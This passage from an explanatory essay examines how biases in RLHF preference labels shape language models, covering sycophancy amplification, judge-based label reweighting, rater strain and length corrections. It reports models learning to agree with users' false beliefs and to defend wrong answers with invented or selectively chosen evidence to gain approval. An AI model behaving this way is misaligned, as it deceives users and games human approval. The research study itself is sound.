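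Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite an earlier finding that raters prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. They took factual questions, added a false belief such as "I think the answer is X", and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As the number of candidate answers grew, picking the highest-scoring one led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others, so the direction of the bias in the reward predicted how behaviour would change.

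### Weighting labels by rationality

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but gives each label its own β. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The weight is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a label loses half its weight, and k determines how sharply the weight falls.

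The paper's example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three raters choose the second answer and one chooses the first, and the judge gives the second answer a D of 0.6 and the first a D of 0.1. With the settings for the paper's larger dataset, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, each label favoring the second answer gets a weight of about 0.002, and the label favoring the first gets almost 1. The reward model therefore learns to score the first answer higher, although most raters chose the second.

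The researchers took multiple-choice questions designed to reveal biases and, instead of using human raters, made up labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They scored the trained language models against the answers that the datasets treated as correct or least biased. On the larger dataset, the model was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training and about 2 per cent after training with a fixed β. On the smaller one, which had only 21 test questions, it was right 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for a fixed β.

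The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, the method raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. For the four types where it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most one point. The method also relied partly on known answers. On the larger dataset, the researchers used 20 examples of each bias to find where the judge's verdicts were systematically backwards and reversed them, and they chose the values of k and θ that worked best on questions with known answers.

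Because β varies, the formula also cannot describe how a person chooses. If the first answer is really worth 1 more than the second, a β of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the first, while a β of 0.002 gives a 50 per cent chance of choosing the second. These chances add up to more than 100 per cent. The method is better understood as a rule for deciding which labels to trust, and in practice it favours the judge over the raters.

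This works well for the Linda puzzle, where the judge can recognise a textbook fallacy, but it may work badly for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A judge with that bias could discard the labels of raters who chose the less flattering answer.

The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people are less rational. But experiments on the sure-thing principle, a rule of rational choice, show that some people break it on purpose, and a preference label doesn't record whether the rater would still endorse the choice after reconsidering it.

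### Auditing the conditions of raters' work

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a possible source of bias in the raters' state rather than in the answers they compare. Raters who spend their days reading about abuse, violence or self-harm might come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that ask questions or suggest help. The paper presents this hypothesis, an auditing method and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements. Evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little about people who compare answers.

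Their calculation shows why a small shift could matter. If raters make 20 per cent of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in its favour. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score difference of 0.12. With λ = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3.

Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the shift if they worked under the same conditions. The usual test of a reward model is how well it predicts held-out labels. That test wouldn't reveal the shift, because the same strained raters would have supplied those labels.

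The proposed audit examines language models instead of raters. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline cases such as expressions of suicidal thoughts. Programs measure features of the answers, such as how soon comfort appears and the ratio of comfort to practical suggestions. If the hypothesis is right, the comforting style should be strong in answers to distressed users and absent from neutral answers.

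The pilot would compare three successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, and check the programs' classifications against human annotations of the same text. This would test whether the programs measure style reliably, but the pilot has no record of what raters or users really wanted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that a positive result wouldn't show that strain had caused the style. Attributing the style to strained raters would be especially hard for this model, because another language model, GPT-4o, rated the newly generated comparisons.

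A direct test would follow the same raters as their exposure to distressing material grows, but only the companies have the records this requires. Another would assign people to different conditions in an experiment. If their preferences did change, somebody would still have to decide which ones to trust, as with the workers whose choice of snack depended on the time of day. A rater who has just read fifty accounts of grief may be too upset to judge what helps, or may understand better than a fresh rater what a grieving person needs to hear.

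### Questions with and without an answer key

Researchers can measure raters' mistakes on questions about facts, mathematics or code. They can look up a date, check a proof by computer or run a program on test cases, then count how often raters preferred the wrong answer. If raters regularly prefer long wrong answers to short correct ones, they are making a mistake, assuming they want correct answers.

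But developers can often use the same checks to reward correct answers directly, without asking raters. Preference labels are most useful for tasks without such checks. *Lecture 8* of the course based on the RLHF Book, an online textbook, says "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer". Its examples are choosing the better poem or the kinder tone. So we can best test a correction for bias on the tasks where we least need the labels.

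A correction for length that is fitted on factual questions can be wrong for other requests. Suppose researchers find that length adds 0.41 to the score of factual answers regardless of their accuracy, and they subtract 0.41 from the score of every long answer. People who ask for a bedtime story choose the longer of two stories 55 per cent of the time, because they want a longer story. This preference adds 0.20 to the longer story's score. After the correction, the longer story scores 0.21 less than the shorter one, and the language model learns to write stories that are too short.

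Existing corrections for length have had similar results. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 study in which two such methods weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences. On prompts where people favoured the longer answer, the methods more than doubled the failure rate.

Agreement poses the same problem. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising answers that agree with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making the language model more agreeable than it was. Developers can apply this penalty only if they know which beliefs are false. If a user says, "I think I should move home to look after my father", developers cannot look up whether agreeing is flattery or good advice. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to argue with people who had made sound decisions.

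Weighting the raters carries a similar risk. Someone who is bad at finding errors in code may be a good judge of whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere. If developers reduce this person's influence on all tasks because of poor ratings on code, they also discount good ratings on letters.

We could discover these failures in factual questions by checking the answers. For taste and advice, the obvious test is whether the corrected reward still predicts people's choices, but it will predict them less well whether the correction has removed a bias or something people want.

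### When a useful model is enough

Many developers would say that labels don't have to reveal what people truly want, as long as training on them produces a useful model. Manning's textbook chapter *Preference Data* treats the labels as a proxy, needed because nobody can write down human preferences precisely. Rawat likewise concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though the labels only partly determine the reward.

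Movva and colleagues found that visitors to LMArena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. The researchers relabelled the harmful examples and retrained on the result, which improved performance on a safety test by 37 per cent without reducing general performance. They had decided that the model shouldn't give toxic answers and could test whether it did, so they didn't need to find out whether the voters really wanted such answers or had voted for them to see what the model would do.

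This approach is good enough when somebody can judge the result by a standard that doesn't come from the labels, such as a set of test cases for code or a written safety policy. It also works when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, as when a user asks for two drafts of an email and deletes the worse one.

Approval alone is not a sufficient measure of success. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which RLHF taught models to defend incorrect answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. People approved of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly any more correct. The experimenters could see the problem because they knew the correct answers. If the questions had been about whether to leave a job or a marriage, they would have seen only that approval had gone up.
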